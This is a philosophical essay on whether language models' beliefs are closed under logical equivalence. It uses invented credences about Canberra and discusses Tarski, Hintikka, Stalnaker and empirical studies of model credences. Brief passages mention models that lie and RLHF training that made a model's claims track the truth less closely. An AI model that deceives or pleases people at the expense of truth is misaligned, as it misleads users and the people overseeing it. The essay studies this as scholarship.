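# Logical non-omniscience and hyperintensional belief in language models

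## Claims, truth-ascriptions and the closure of belief

Logical omniscience is an idealisation in the formal study of belief. A logically omniscient believer believes everything that follows logically from what it believes. No human comes close to this. A mathematician can accept every axiom of a theory and have no opinion about a theorem that follows from them. Since the 1960s, philosophers have worked on how to describe believers who are not logically omniscient. One family of proposals treats belief as hyperintensional, meaning roughly that a believer can take different attitudes to two contents that are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Similar questions arise for language models, which can affirm a statement and then waver over another that seems to add nothing to it.

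Suppose someone asks a model, in separate conversations, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", and the answers reveal a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.90 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. These and all later numbers about Canberra are invented. The claim, p, is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The truth-ascription, Tp, is that it is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A mismatch is any difference between the model's answers to the two, whatever its cause.

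A mismatch between the two answers is easy to explain mechanically. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the exact text that comes before it. The two questions are different texts, so the model processes them separately, and nothing forces the results to agree. People also tend to write "is it true that" when they are asking about rumours and popular errors, so training on their text could plausibly make a model somewhat more likely to reject a claim when the question is phrased that way. It is much less clear what the mismatch implies about belief.

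### Hesitation, non-closure and denial

Deriving beliefs from credences requires a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a model with credence 0.90 that Canberra is the capital (p) and 0.70 that it is true that Canberra is the capital (Tp) believes p but not Tp. This is non-closure, which means believing p without believing something that follows from it. If its credence in Tp were 0.85, the model would believe both statements, and the mismatch would only be a lower credence in Tp. If its credence in Tp were 0.20, the mismatch would amount to denial, in which the model believes both p and the negation of Tp, provided that its credences in Tp and its negation sum to 1.

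A credence of 0.20 in Tp amounts to a credence of 0.80 in "it is not true that p" only if the model's credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1. Nothing guarantees this for a language model, so an experimenter who wants to establish denial should also ask the model about the negation.

The 0.8 threshold is a choice, and it affects which statements a model counts as believing. A model with credences of 0.90 and 0.70 in two statements believes both if the threshold is 0.65 and neither if it is 0.95. The 0.20 drop in credence is the same at any threshold, which is a reason to report credences alongside any talk of belief.

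Denying a proposition takes more than failing to infer it. In non-closure a belief is missing, which can happen because the believer never considered the matter, ran out of time, lacks a concept or has not noticed the connection. None of these explains a belief in the opposite. A student who accepts the axioms of geometry but has never thought about some distant theorem believes neither the theorem nor its negation. To believe that the theorem is false, he would need something further, such as a slip in a calculation or a bad textbook. Someone who believes p and has no belief about Tp has an incomplete set of beliefs that can all be true together, whereas someone who believes both p and not-Tp has beliefs that cannot all be true. Hesitation over Tp is therefore not enough to show that a model contradicts itself, and the figures of 0.90 and 0.70 do not show that it believes not-Tp.

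### From a claim to its truth

All of this assumes that Tp follows from p. The usual justification is Tarski's (1944) schema "X is true if, and only if, p", where a sentence replaces "p" and a name of that sentence replaces "X". In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski counts a definition of truth as adequate if all such equivalences follow from it. In the present case, the equivalence is that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true if, and only if, Canberra is the capital of Australia.

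The quotation marks on the left form the name of a string of English words, while the same words on the right are used to talk about a city. Tarski chose sentences as the things that are true or false, and he concluded that truth is always relative to a language, because one string of words can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another.

He also showed that the schema leads to contradiction in any language that can name its own sentences, contains its own word "true" and obeys the ordinary laws of logic. In such a language, "This sentence is not true" would be true if and only if it was not true. His remedy, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, was to define truth for one language inside a second, essentially stronger one. People mostly question language models in English, which has no such division. The Canberra sentence still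 causes no contradiction, because it does not mention truth or itself.

"It is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia" does not seem to be about a string of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) accordingly separates two versions of the schema, one for the sentence "p" and one for the proposition that p, which is roughly what the sentence expresses. "The sentence 'p' is true" follows from p only with the further premise that the sentence means that p. Båve's *Deflationism and the Primary Truth Bearer* traces this point to Casimir Lewy in 1947 and discusses an example from Hartry Field. If English speakers had used the word "white" differently, the sentence "grass is white" might have been true even though grass would still have been green.

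Doubt about the extra premise can explain a large gap between the two credences. If the 0.70 had come from a question about the sentence in quotation marks, a believer whose credences obeyed the laws of probability could hold both 0.90 and 0.70, provided that its credence in the premise about meaning, m, was no higher than 0.80. (The claim and the premise together entail that the sentence is true, so their joint credence, which is at least 0.90 + m − 1, cannot exceed 0.70.) That much doubt makes sense for a sentence in a half-learned language, but it is hard to believe of a model fluent in English and a plain English sentence. "It is true that p" is a cleaner test because it needs no premise about what any words mean, and Tp always stands for that form.

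The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three readings of the "if, and only if" that links p and Tp. The two sides may have the same meaning, they may differ in meaning but have the same truth value in every possible world, or they may merely happen to have the same truth value. Gottlob Frege seems to have held the first view, which is the strongest. He wrote that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "It is true that I smell the scent of violets". If he was right, believing p is the same as believing Tp, and no mismatch could come from two beliefs with different contents. The second reading allows p and Tp to have different contents, though they are true in the same possible worlds. The third and weakest reading provides no logical connection that a believer could fail to follow.

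Many people find it intuitive, contrary to Frege, that someone could believe that snow is white without believing that it is true that snow is white. Båve replies that a report that someone does so is literally a contradiction, and that hearers charitably take it to convey something else, perhaps that the person does not apply the word "true" to the proposition.

### Three closure principles

A set is closed under a relation when it contains whatever stands in that relation to its members. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles*, the simplest closure principle for knowledge is that if someone knows that p, and p entails q, then they know that q. There are three distinct versions for belief.

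- Closure under implication: if S believes p, and p implies q, then S believes q.
- Closure under known implication: if S believes p, and S knows that p implies q, then S believes q.
- Closure under logical equivalence: if S believes p, and p and q imply each other, then S believes q.

Closure under implication is plainly false of people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, every statement implies every theorem of logic, so if closure held, anyone who knew anything would know every theorem, including those too complicated to grasp. Closure under known implication avoids this objection because it applies only to implications that believers have noticed.

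Closure of belief under logical equivalence is a stronger demand than it looks. If whoever believes a conjunction also believes each half of it, then closure under equivalence leads to the implausible principle that belief is closed under logical implication. Suppose p implies q. Then p is logically equivalent to "p and q", so a believer who satisfies closure under equivalence and believes p also believes "p and q", and therefore believes q.

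If p and Tp are logically equivalent, a model that assigns 0.90 to p and 0.70 to Tp breaches closure under equivalence, and therefore closure under implication. It also breaches closure under known implication if it knows that p implies Tp, but we would need a separate question to test that. This last breach would be the hardest to excuse, because the inference takes only one step.

If belief means credence above a threshold, a believer can be coherent, meaning that its credences obey the laws of probability, and still fail to believe what several of its beliefs jointly imply. Three independent claims with credences of 0.90 each have a joint credence of 0.729, which is below the 0.8 threshold. This doesn't excuse a failure to believe Tp while believing p, because Tp follows from p alone, and a coherent believer never gives a consequence of one premise less credence than the premise.

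### How possible worlds deliver omniscience

The implausible principle comes from the most widely used formal model of knowledge and belief, not from observing believers. Jaakko Hintikka set out the model in 1962, using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) presents it, someone knows a statement when it is true in every world compatible with that person's information. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* records that Hintikka later applied the same division between compatible and incompatible worlds to any propositional attitude, including belief. In this model, a believer believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs.

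Three worlds are enough to see what follows.

| World | Capital of Australia | Weather in Canberra | Do the beliefs leave it open? | p | Tp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Canberra | rain | yes | true | true |
| w2 | Canberra | dry | yes | true | true |
| w3 | Sydney | dry | no | false | false |

The claim p is true at w1 and w2, the two open worlds, so the believer believes p. "It is raining in Canberra" is true at w1 and false at w2, so the believer has no belief about the rain. If q follows logically from p, then q is true at every world where p is true. So q is true at w1 and w2, and the believer believes q, however many worlds there are and however hard it is to prove q from p. The believer also believes anything that several of their beliefs jointly imply, because those beliefs are all true at every open world. Theorems of logic are true at every world, so the believer believes all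 of them too. Believing every theorem and every logical consequence of one's beliefs is called logical omniscience.

The last column shows how the model treats the Canberra mismatch. Because Tp is true at exactly the worlds where p is true, non-closure between them is impossible. Denial is also impossible unless the beliefs leave no world open. Replacing belief with credence doesn't help. If the worlds have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, then p and Tp both get 0.9, and they would get equal credence under any other weights.

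The closure of belief under entailment follows from modelling a state of belief as a set of worlds, so it is not evidence about believers. Hintikka saw the problem, and wrote that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". His first response was to keep the model and change the vocabulary. He held that someone who knows the axioms of a theory but cannot state its remote consequences is not inconsistent. He called the consequences "defensible" given what the person knows, and their denials "indefensible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this applies a word of blame to propositions when the shortcoming lies in the person's limited powers. His proposal still allows a rational person to say "I know that p but I don't know whether q", while treating outright denial of q as worse.

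### Intension and hyperintension

A statement's intension is the set of possible worlds where it is true. In the table, p and Tp have the same intension, the set containing w1 and w2. A hyperintension is a content fine enough to distinguish statements that have the same intension. A notion such as belief is hyperintensional if replacing a statement with another that has the same intension can turn a true report into a false one. Max Cresswell introduced the idea in 1975.

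*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England was not ignorant of whether England could avoid a war with France. He had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to credit him with a view on whether England could avoid a nuclear war with France. Yet "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot", since the second half is a truth of logic. The two statements therefore have the same intension, but the king grasps only the first. Kubyshkina and Petrolo respond by giving each statement a topic as well as an intension. The topic is what the statement is about, and a person may or may not grasp it.

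The example makes a good case that attitudes can be hyperintensional, but it applies less easily to the Canberra case. Tp adds the concept of truth to p, and a model that can discuss truth at length does not obviously lack that concept in the way that William lacked the concept of a nuclear weapon. If a language model does believe one of p and Tp without the other, the explanation is probably something other than a missing concept. The example also illustrates only non-closure, since nobody supposes that William rejected the longer statement.

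### Reading a credence from a language model

So far we have taken the figures 0.90 and 0.70 as given. There are four main ways to obtain such figures from a model, and they can give different results.

A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Anyone can ask the model to state a probability ("How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that Canberra is the capital of Australia?"). The number in the reply is a report, generated as text like the rest of the model's output, and it may differ from the probability that the same model answers "yes".

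Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times, with the usual randomness in the model's choice of words, and counting the answers. For one-word answers at the standard setting, the share of each answer approaches its next-token probability. If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, the shares also reflect variation in that reasoning. The shares are subject to sampling error. With 100 independent answers to each question, a gap between 0.90 and 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05 and stands out clearly. With 20 answers each, the standard error is about 0.12, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

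The remaining method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, instead of its answers. A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to detect a property such as truth from these activations, gives each statement a score.

The best worked-out definition belongs to the next-token method. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, begin with the probability that the model continues the question "Is it the case that p?" with "yes". They find this too low as a measure of credence, for two reasons. A model can assent in other words, such as "yeah" or "indeed". It can also avoid the question, for instance by replying that as an AI language model it cannot address such issues, and the probability of those replies has no bearing on how strongly it believes p. So they add up the probabilities of all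 the assenting answers to get as(p), add up the probabilities of all the dissenting answers to get ds(p), and leave everything else out:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The result is the assent credence. In the Canberra example, suppose the question about the claim draws assent with probability 0.81, dissent with probability 0.09, and otherwise an evasive answer. The credence in p is then 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.90. If the question about the truth-ascription draws assent with probability 0.56 and dissent with probability 0.24, the credence in Tp is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. The raw assent figures differ by 0.25 and the credences by 0.20, so counting the evasive answers would have made the mismatch look larger here. But the formula also discards how often the model is evasive. A model that assented with probability 0.09, dissented with probability 0.01 and was otherwise evasive would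 also have a credence of 0.90, though it would be odd to treat it as equally convinced.

In practice one can rarely list every way of assenting, and Hofweber and colleagues offer a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no". How close it comes to the full figure is an empirical matter for each model. They leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p", because they want to be able to ask separately whether a model's expressions of confidence fit its credence. And they restrict the definition to revealed belief, the belief that shows in answers to questions; a model that had learned to lie would defeat it. (Whether a model has beliefs for these numbers to measure is a further matter.)

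Their definition also does not require assent to not-p to equal dissent from p. They regard this as a requirement of rationality, which a believer can fail to meet and still have credences. This choice suits the study of mismatches, because a definition that required coherence could not be used to detect incoherence. It also means that a credence of 0.20 in Tp does not by itself settle whether the model denies Tp.

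Hofweber and colleagues' definition is difficult to apply unchanged to the Canberra example because, in ordinary English, "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" means nearly the same as "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" A researcher who uses their question for p is already asking something close to Tp, and one who uses it for Tp is asking whether it is the case that it is true that p, which stacks one truth-ascription on another. A small difference between those two answers would be little evidence about the bare claim. The prefix "is it the case that" still suits their purpose, a single procedure for any proposition, because it attaches to any declarative sentence without changing its word order. To compare p with Tp, though, a researcher has to keep the formula and change the question, to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" for the claim and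 "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" for the truth-ascription. These two questions differ in wording and possibly also in content, and the formula cannot separate the effects of these differences on the answer.

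## The case that no belief has failed to close

Someone can accept both Canberra figures, 0.90 for the claim (p) and 0.70 for the truth-ascription (Tp), and still deny that any belief has failed to close. The model may have no beliefs, in which case closure doesn't apply, because it is a property of sets of beliefs. Or the model may have a single belief about the capital of Australia and report it differently depending on the question. These two positions are incompatible, but on either one the mismatch is only in the model's answers.

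### Predicting text without believing it

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), released weeks after ChatGPT, is the best-known denial that language models have beliefs. Shanahan distinguishes the bare language model, which only predicts the next token, from the chatbot that engineers build around it. On his account, someone who gives the bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, and "the Shire" is an equally good answer when the prompt is about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed. The first answer states a fact and the second comes from a novel, but the model produces both in the same way.

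Shanahan allows that such a model might know which words tend to follow which. But he distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In his example, a model may know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it cannot know that twinkle twinkle little, because those words don't state anything that could be known.

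On this account, the figures 0.90 and 0.70 for the two Canberra questions are estimates of how often "yes" follows two different strings of words. Both could be right, and no closure principle connects them, because how often "yes" follows one string doesn't determine how often it follows the other.

Shanahan thought it at least made sense to ask whether a chatbot has beliefs. His answer in 2022 was no, because a simple question-answering system could not check its words against the world and revise them accordingly. It therefore could not use "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. If he was right, a chatbot that answered "yes" to Tp did not ascribe truth to p in the ordinary sense.

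Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explained that his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that he had never meant to rule out beliefs on metaphysical grounds. People first used the word for creatures that can, for example, walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. It becomes gradually more appropriate as engineers give a system image input, web retrieval, the ability to run code and finally a body. Many current systems have everything on that list except the body, so his verdict on the simple chatbots of 2022 does not apply to them, though it still applies to the bare model, which produces the next-token probabilities used to calculate an assent credence.

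### Arational or irrational

Hofweber and colleagues grant more than Shanahan did. They assume that a model's internal states represent the world, but argue that these states may still not be beliefs. When someone imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant, the falsity of what they imagine is not a defect, though it would be in a belief with the same content. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a representation with a different standard is not a belief.

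A pre-trained model has only learned to predict text. Its developers adjust it until its probabilities match the training text, so the standard for its internal states is how well they help with that, rather than truth. This holds even if the model contains a detailed picture of the world. If a false but simpler picture predicted the text better, it would be the better picture for the model to have.

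Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model is arational, meaning that the norms of rationality do not apply to it, just as they do not apply to a toaster. A person with contradictory beliefs is instead irrational, because they fall short of norms that do apply to them. On this view, a pre-trained model that gives 0.90 to p and 0.70 to Tp would not violate any norm that applies to it.

Hofweber and colleagues make an exception for models with a further connection to the truth. Developers can provide one by rewarding truthful answers during fine-tuning, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that rate well. They can also connect the model to a camera, or train it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough, because the argument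 concerns the function of the model's internal states. With a suitable connection, those states can acquire the function of being true, and the demand for consistency then applies to them. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they believe to be true rather than what is true, and they leave open how direct the connection has to be.

Shanahan gave fine-tuning much less weight. In 2022 he held that it only slightly skews the distribution, so that the model predicts words that are likely to come next and would also please users and raters. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that any implicit beliefs models have are about correlations between tokens, because models learn to predict tokens throughout training. This inference seems too quick, because what a process selects for need not be what the resulting states are about. By the same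 reasoning, every animal's beliefs would be about reproduction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make the corresponding point about goals in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They note that one could say every animal aims to maximise its genetic fitness, but nobody expects animals to think about it.

Human feedback does not always reward truth, which is a problem for the exception for truth-tuned models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The paper used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the model's explicit claims followed the information it was given. This value fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after the training. The model's beliefs, as estimated from multiple-choice questions, did not deteriorate in the same way, so greater confusion about the truth does not fully explain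 the drop.

Hofweber and colleagues count models fine-tuned with RLHF as tuned for truthfulness, but this result suggests that they are too generous. Whether a given model qualifies depends on what its raters rewarded. The result is also awkward for their criterion, because something in the model kept track of the truth even though the reward favoured pleasing people. If no part of training gave that state the function of being true, they would have to deny that it is a belief, even though it looks like the model's best candidate for one.

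### Learning from inconsistent text

Even when a model is subject to norms of rationality, Hofweber and colleagues think it hard to blame the model for an inconsistency. People learn from a world without contradictions, so their beliefs should contain none, but language models learn from text whose writers contradict one another. An accurate model of such text might assign a probability above 0.5 to both a claim and its negation. Fine-tuning for truthfulness adds a demand for consistency, but the model must still fit its training text. If it then gives inconsistent answers, it may have failed to meet the demand for consistency or succeeded in learning the text, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

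The argument needs some adjustment for Canberra. Hardly anyone writes both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that this is not true, so the text does not contradict itself in the relevant way. The answers to the two questions in the text may still differ, because people tend to ask "is it true that" about rumours. This could explain a drop from 0.90 to 0.70, but it would be a strained explanation of outright denial, given how much text says plainly that Canberra is the capital.

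A researcher would have to know how consistent the training text is to find out how much of an inconsistency comes from it. Nobody can check this for the text of the internet. Even for sentences built only from "and", "or" and "not", no efficient general method is known for deciding whether they can all be true together. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose training models from scratch on partly synthetic text. They report that in a companion study, a model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence built into the text. To test p and Tp this way, researchers would need text in which "yes" is the answer to each equally often. If a model trained on that text still showed a mismatch, uneven answers in the text could not be the reason.

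### Contents without a fine grain

Closure also presupposes that a believer's contents come in separate units, so that one can be present while another is missing. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) claims that current models lack such units and that this is why they produce fluent falsehoods. It defines a proposition by its role, as a discrete, recombinable unit with a truth value or a probability, which one can find and change independently of others, and which training or design has linked to some checkable state of affairs.

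The evidence comes partly from attempts to edit single facts in a model. In one experiment that the paper cites, researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek", and the model then became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the model had a separate entry for each fact, correcting one should not have affected the other. The paper cites the same instability as an objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who hopes to find propositional contents in a network's middle layers. If the paper is right, models do not have separate entries for facts, so the Canberra case cannot be explained by a missing entry for p or Tp.

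But requiring each proposition to be separately changeable is demanding. People cannot revise one belief and guarantee that all their others stay the same, and a failed edit may show only that the editing method is crude. A believer also may not need a separate internal entry for each thing it believes. Smith and colleagues hold that an explicit representation might be sufficient for a belief but is not necessary.

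Some writers are willing to attribute beliefs to models but doubt that the content of a belief is always precise. In their example, a person arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. Many propositions fit what the person says and does, such as that the keycard is on the bed, somewhere in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. There may be no deeper fact about which of these the person believes.

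Believing p and believing that p is true (Tp) are, if anything, harder to tell apart than believing that a keycard is on the bed and believing that it is in a coat pocket. Someone who thinks the keycard is on the bed will look there first. But a tourist who wants to see Australia's parliament will book the same flight whether we describe her as believing that Canberra is the capital or as believing that it is true that Canberra is the capital. If only the use of the word "true" distinguishes the two beliefs, they may be one state described in two ways.

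But a belief's content is indeterminate only where rival descriptions of it make the same predictions. If a model answers the two questions differently, an observer has at least one way to tell the descriptions apart. The keycard argument makes it reasonable to doubt that the 0.20 gap is between two beliefs, but it doesn't explain the gap.

### One belief behind many answers

Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational given them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes it to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by assuming it acts rationally on beliefs and desires is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, neither a system's training objective nor the way it stores information matters, so the arguments against belief in the preceding sections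 lose most of their force. Goldstein and Levinstein also take the possibility of beliefs in models seriously, but in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* they look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

*AI Wellbeing* also quotes a related definition by the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, on which to believe something is to be disposed, in suitable circumstances, to act as if a certain state of affairs obtained. "Canberra is the capital" and "it is true that Canberra is the capital" seem to describe the same state of affairs. On this definition, both questions would elicit a single belief.

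An interpreter does not have to take every answer at face value. When a friend who knows Australia well once says "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", people assume it was a slip of the tongue. The one-belief position likewise attributes the 0.70 to a question that the model tends to answer too cautiously.

In practice the method is harder to apply to models than to people. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle, in which knowing two helps to predict the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. A model that only converses also takes no actions apart from its words, so when it contradicts itself, observers have no other behavior to help them tell which statement reflects its belief.

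### A single latent number

If a single credence underlies a model's answers, an observer should be able to infer it from some of them and use it to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In every case, the model had to judge something uncertain from evidence. In one domain, it read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read a transcript of the party game Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether the average outcome would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

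Each model gave 16 outputs per case. One was a probability between 0 and 1, and two were judgements of likelihood with five options each. The other 13 were decisions between two options, such as whether to screen the patient.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a degree of belief z for each case, which nobody observes directly. Each decision depends on z according to the formula

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

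Here a = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as recommending screening. The logit of a probability x is the logarithm of its odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.20 for 0.90. Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same across all the cases in a domain, while z changes from case to case. A higher α makes the model more likely to act in response to that prompt whatever it believes, and a higher β makes its decisions depend more sharply on z. The model's stated probability equals z on average, which puts z on an ordinary scale of credence.

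The restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour if its relation to the outputs were flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. They also treat the 16 outputs as independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything the outputs have in common.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z, the latent number for each case, from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions place in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 per cent of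 the predictive performance above chance. Adding a second latent number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

Some of the prompts set the same decision threshold in different ways. One told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. Another offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A third said that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone maximising the expected result would switch from no to yes at the same credence in all three. Weaker models often switched at different points, and many accepted a bet only at a higher z. The strongest models largely avoided both inconsistencies.

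These weaker models are the best precedent for explaining the Canberra case with a single belief. Their answers conflicted on the surface, but the answers to all three kinds of prompt rose and fell with the same z. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model has degrees of belief but converts them into answers inconsistently. A similar inconsistency could lower the answer to "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" without a second belief.

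Errors in reporting do not explain all the variation between answers, however. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case and sampled five probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case was associated with which passage preceded them. Reasoning seems to change what the model believes in that conversation. A model asked two questions in separate conversations could therefore believe to different degrees, even if it reported each degree of belief perfectly.

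### An offset in reporting or in belief

The matched prompts in the Smolin and Wilder experiment change the decision but keep the uncertain event the same. They do not compare equivalent sentences. For example, none of the kidney-disease prompts asks whether it is true that the patient has the disease. The Canberra comparison adds "it is true that" to the sentence and keeps the kind of question the same.

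We could still fit their formula to the Canberra answers, again with invented numbers. For p, we take α to be 0 and β to be 1, so the answer equals z, which is 0.90. If β is also 1 for the truth-ascription, an answer of 0.70 requires an α of ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about −1.35. The analysis would then describe a model with one belief and a bias against answering "yes" to questions that begin "Is it true that". The same α would produce quite different gaps between the two answers for other claims.

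| z | Answer to p | Answer to Tp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Now suppose instead that the model has a separate credence in Tp, always 1.35 lower than its credence in p on the logit scale, and reports both exactly. It would give every answer in the table. More generally, if the credence in Tp differs from z by a constant δ on that scale, the formula for the answer to Tp becomes

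logit Pr(yes to Tp) = α + β(logit(z) + δ) = (α + βδ) + β logit(z)

The answers determine only the sum α + βδ. An analysis that allows only one credence per case assumes that δ is 0, so it must attribute the whole offset to α, the reporting habit.

The headline results would not reveal the error, because concordance depends on the order of the predictions and a constant offset leaves that order unchanged. A second latent number would not help either, because it is useful only for differences that vary from case to case. The failure to find a second dimension is therefore evidence against two credences that drift apart unpredictably, but not against two that differ by a fixed amount.

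Smolin and Wilder's design could be used to separate the two explanations. A researcher could give a model each kind of prompt in two versions, one about p and one about Tp. The versions about p would give an α and a β for each kind of prompt. If the model has a lower credence in Tp than in p, the same δ should appear in the stated probability, the bets, the thresholds and the yes-or-no answers after each is adjusted for its own α and β. If the model merely tends to answer "Is it true that" questions cautiously, the offset should appear in the yes-or-no answers and shrink or vanish elsewhere.

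For Canberra, a suitable bet would gain one point if the statement is true and lose four if it is false. It is worth taking at any credence above 0.80. At 0.90 the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points, and at 0.70 the expected loss is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points. A model that takes the bet on both p and Tp, and states a probability of 0.90 for both, has an offset only in its yes-or-no answers. A model that takes the bet on p, refuses it on Tp and states 0.90 and 0.70 has an offset that follows the sentence from one kind of answer to another. (Smolin and Wilder's own bets would not distinguish the two models, because all of them are worth taking at any credence above a third.)

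One could still save the one-belief position by attributing to the model a separate habit for each kind of prompt about Tp. Interpretationists have some reason to try this, since they look for the beliefs of a rational agent, and a rational agent would give equivalent statements the same credence. But if all those habits produced the same offset, a second credence would make the same predictions with one number instead of one for each habit. An interpretationist who cares about prediction should then accept the second credence.

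The model might also have a single belief if the words "it is true that" lower its credence in p itself for as long as they are in the conversation. Smith and colleagues stress that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. To test this explanation, the researcher could ask for the probability of p straight after offering the bet on Tp. An answer of 0.70 would suggest that the model has one credence, which the wording lowered. If the model still gave 0.90 for p while refusing the bet on Tp, this explanation would fail too.

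## The case that one content is held in separate compartments

If the words "it is true that" lower a model's credence in p while they are in the conversation, some feature the model already had must explain why. Fragmentation, the view that one believer holds several bodies of belief, each active in different circumstances, offers an explanation. On this view, p and Tp are a single proposition, the set of possible worlds where Canberra is the capital of Australia. The model has a credence of 0.90 in that proposition in one compartment and 0.70 in another, and the wording of the question determines which compartment it draws on.

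### Ignorance of words and divided belief

Robert Stalnaker defended the possible-worlds model in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He could not drop its closure principles, because they follow from his theory of belief, as Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. For Stalnaker, to believe P is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if P is true, and because of P or something that entails P. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every circumstance where P is, so a state that tracks P in this way also tracks Q. He therefore gave two explanations of why people seem to miss consequences of their beliefs.

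The first is that they do not know what a sentence expresses. On this model, a student who hesitates over a complicated tautology doubts that the string of symbols expresses the necessary proposition, because the student cannot doubt the proposition itself. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of someone walking around in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, and is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale.

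This reply works for "the sentence 'Canberra is the capital of Australia' is true", which follows from p only with a premise about what the sentence means. It works poorly for Tp, because the model would have to be unsure whether "it is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia" expresses the proposition that Canberra is the capital. That is hard to believe of a model that can explain the phrase "it is true that".

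Stalnaker needed a second reply even for logic. Suppose a student knows that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the system's rules lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth. If the student's knowledge were closed under logical consequence, he would know this of every theorem, but he obviously does not. Stalnaker answered that the student may hold the relevant facts in separate belief states. Each state is consistent and closed, but the student has not combined them, so he misses whatever follows only from both together. A person can be "in two stable belief states" at once, each of which shows in different kinds of situations. In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience* (1991), Stalnaker noted that a believer can store information in a way that makes it accessible for some purposes and not for others.

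Only this second reply has much chance of explaining a mismatch over "it is true that p", because it does not require ignorance of words. But the student's belief states contain different facts, which together have a consequence that neither has alone. In the Canberra case, "it is true that p" follows from p alone, so there is nothing to combine, and the compartments have to differ over Canberra itself.

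### Information for a purpose

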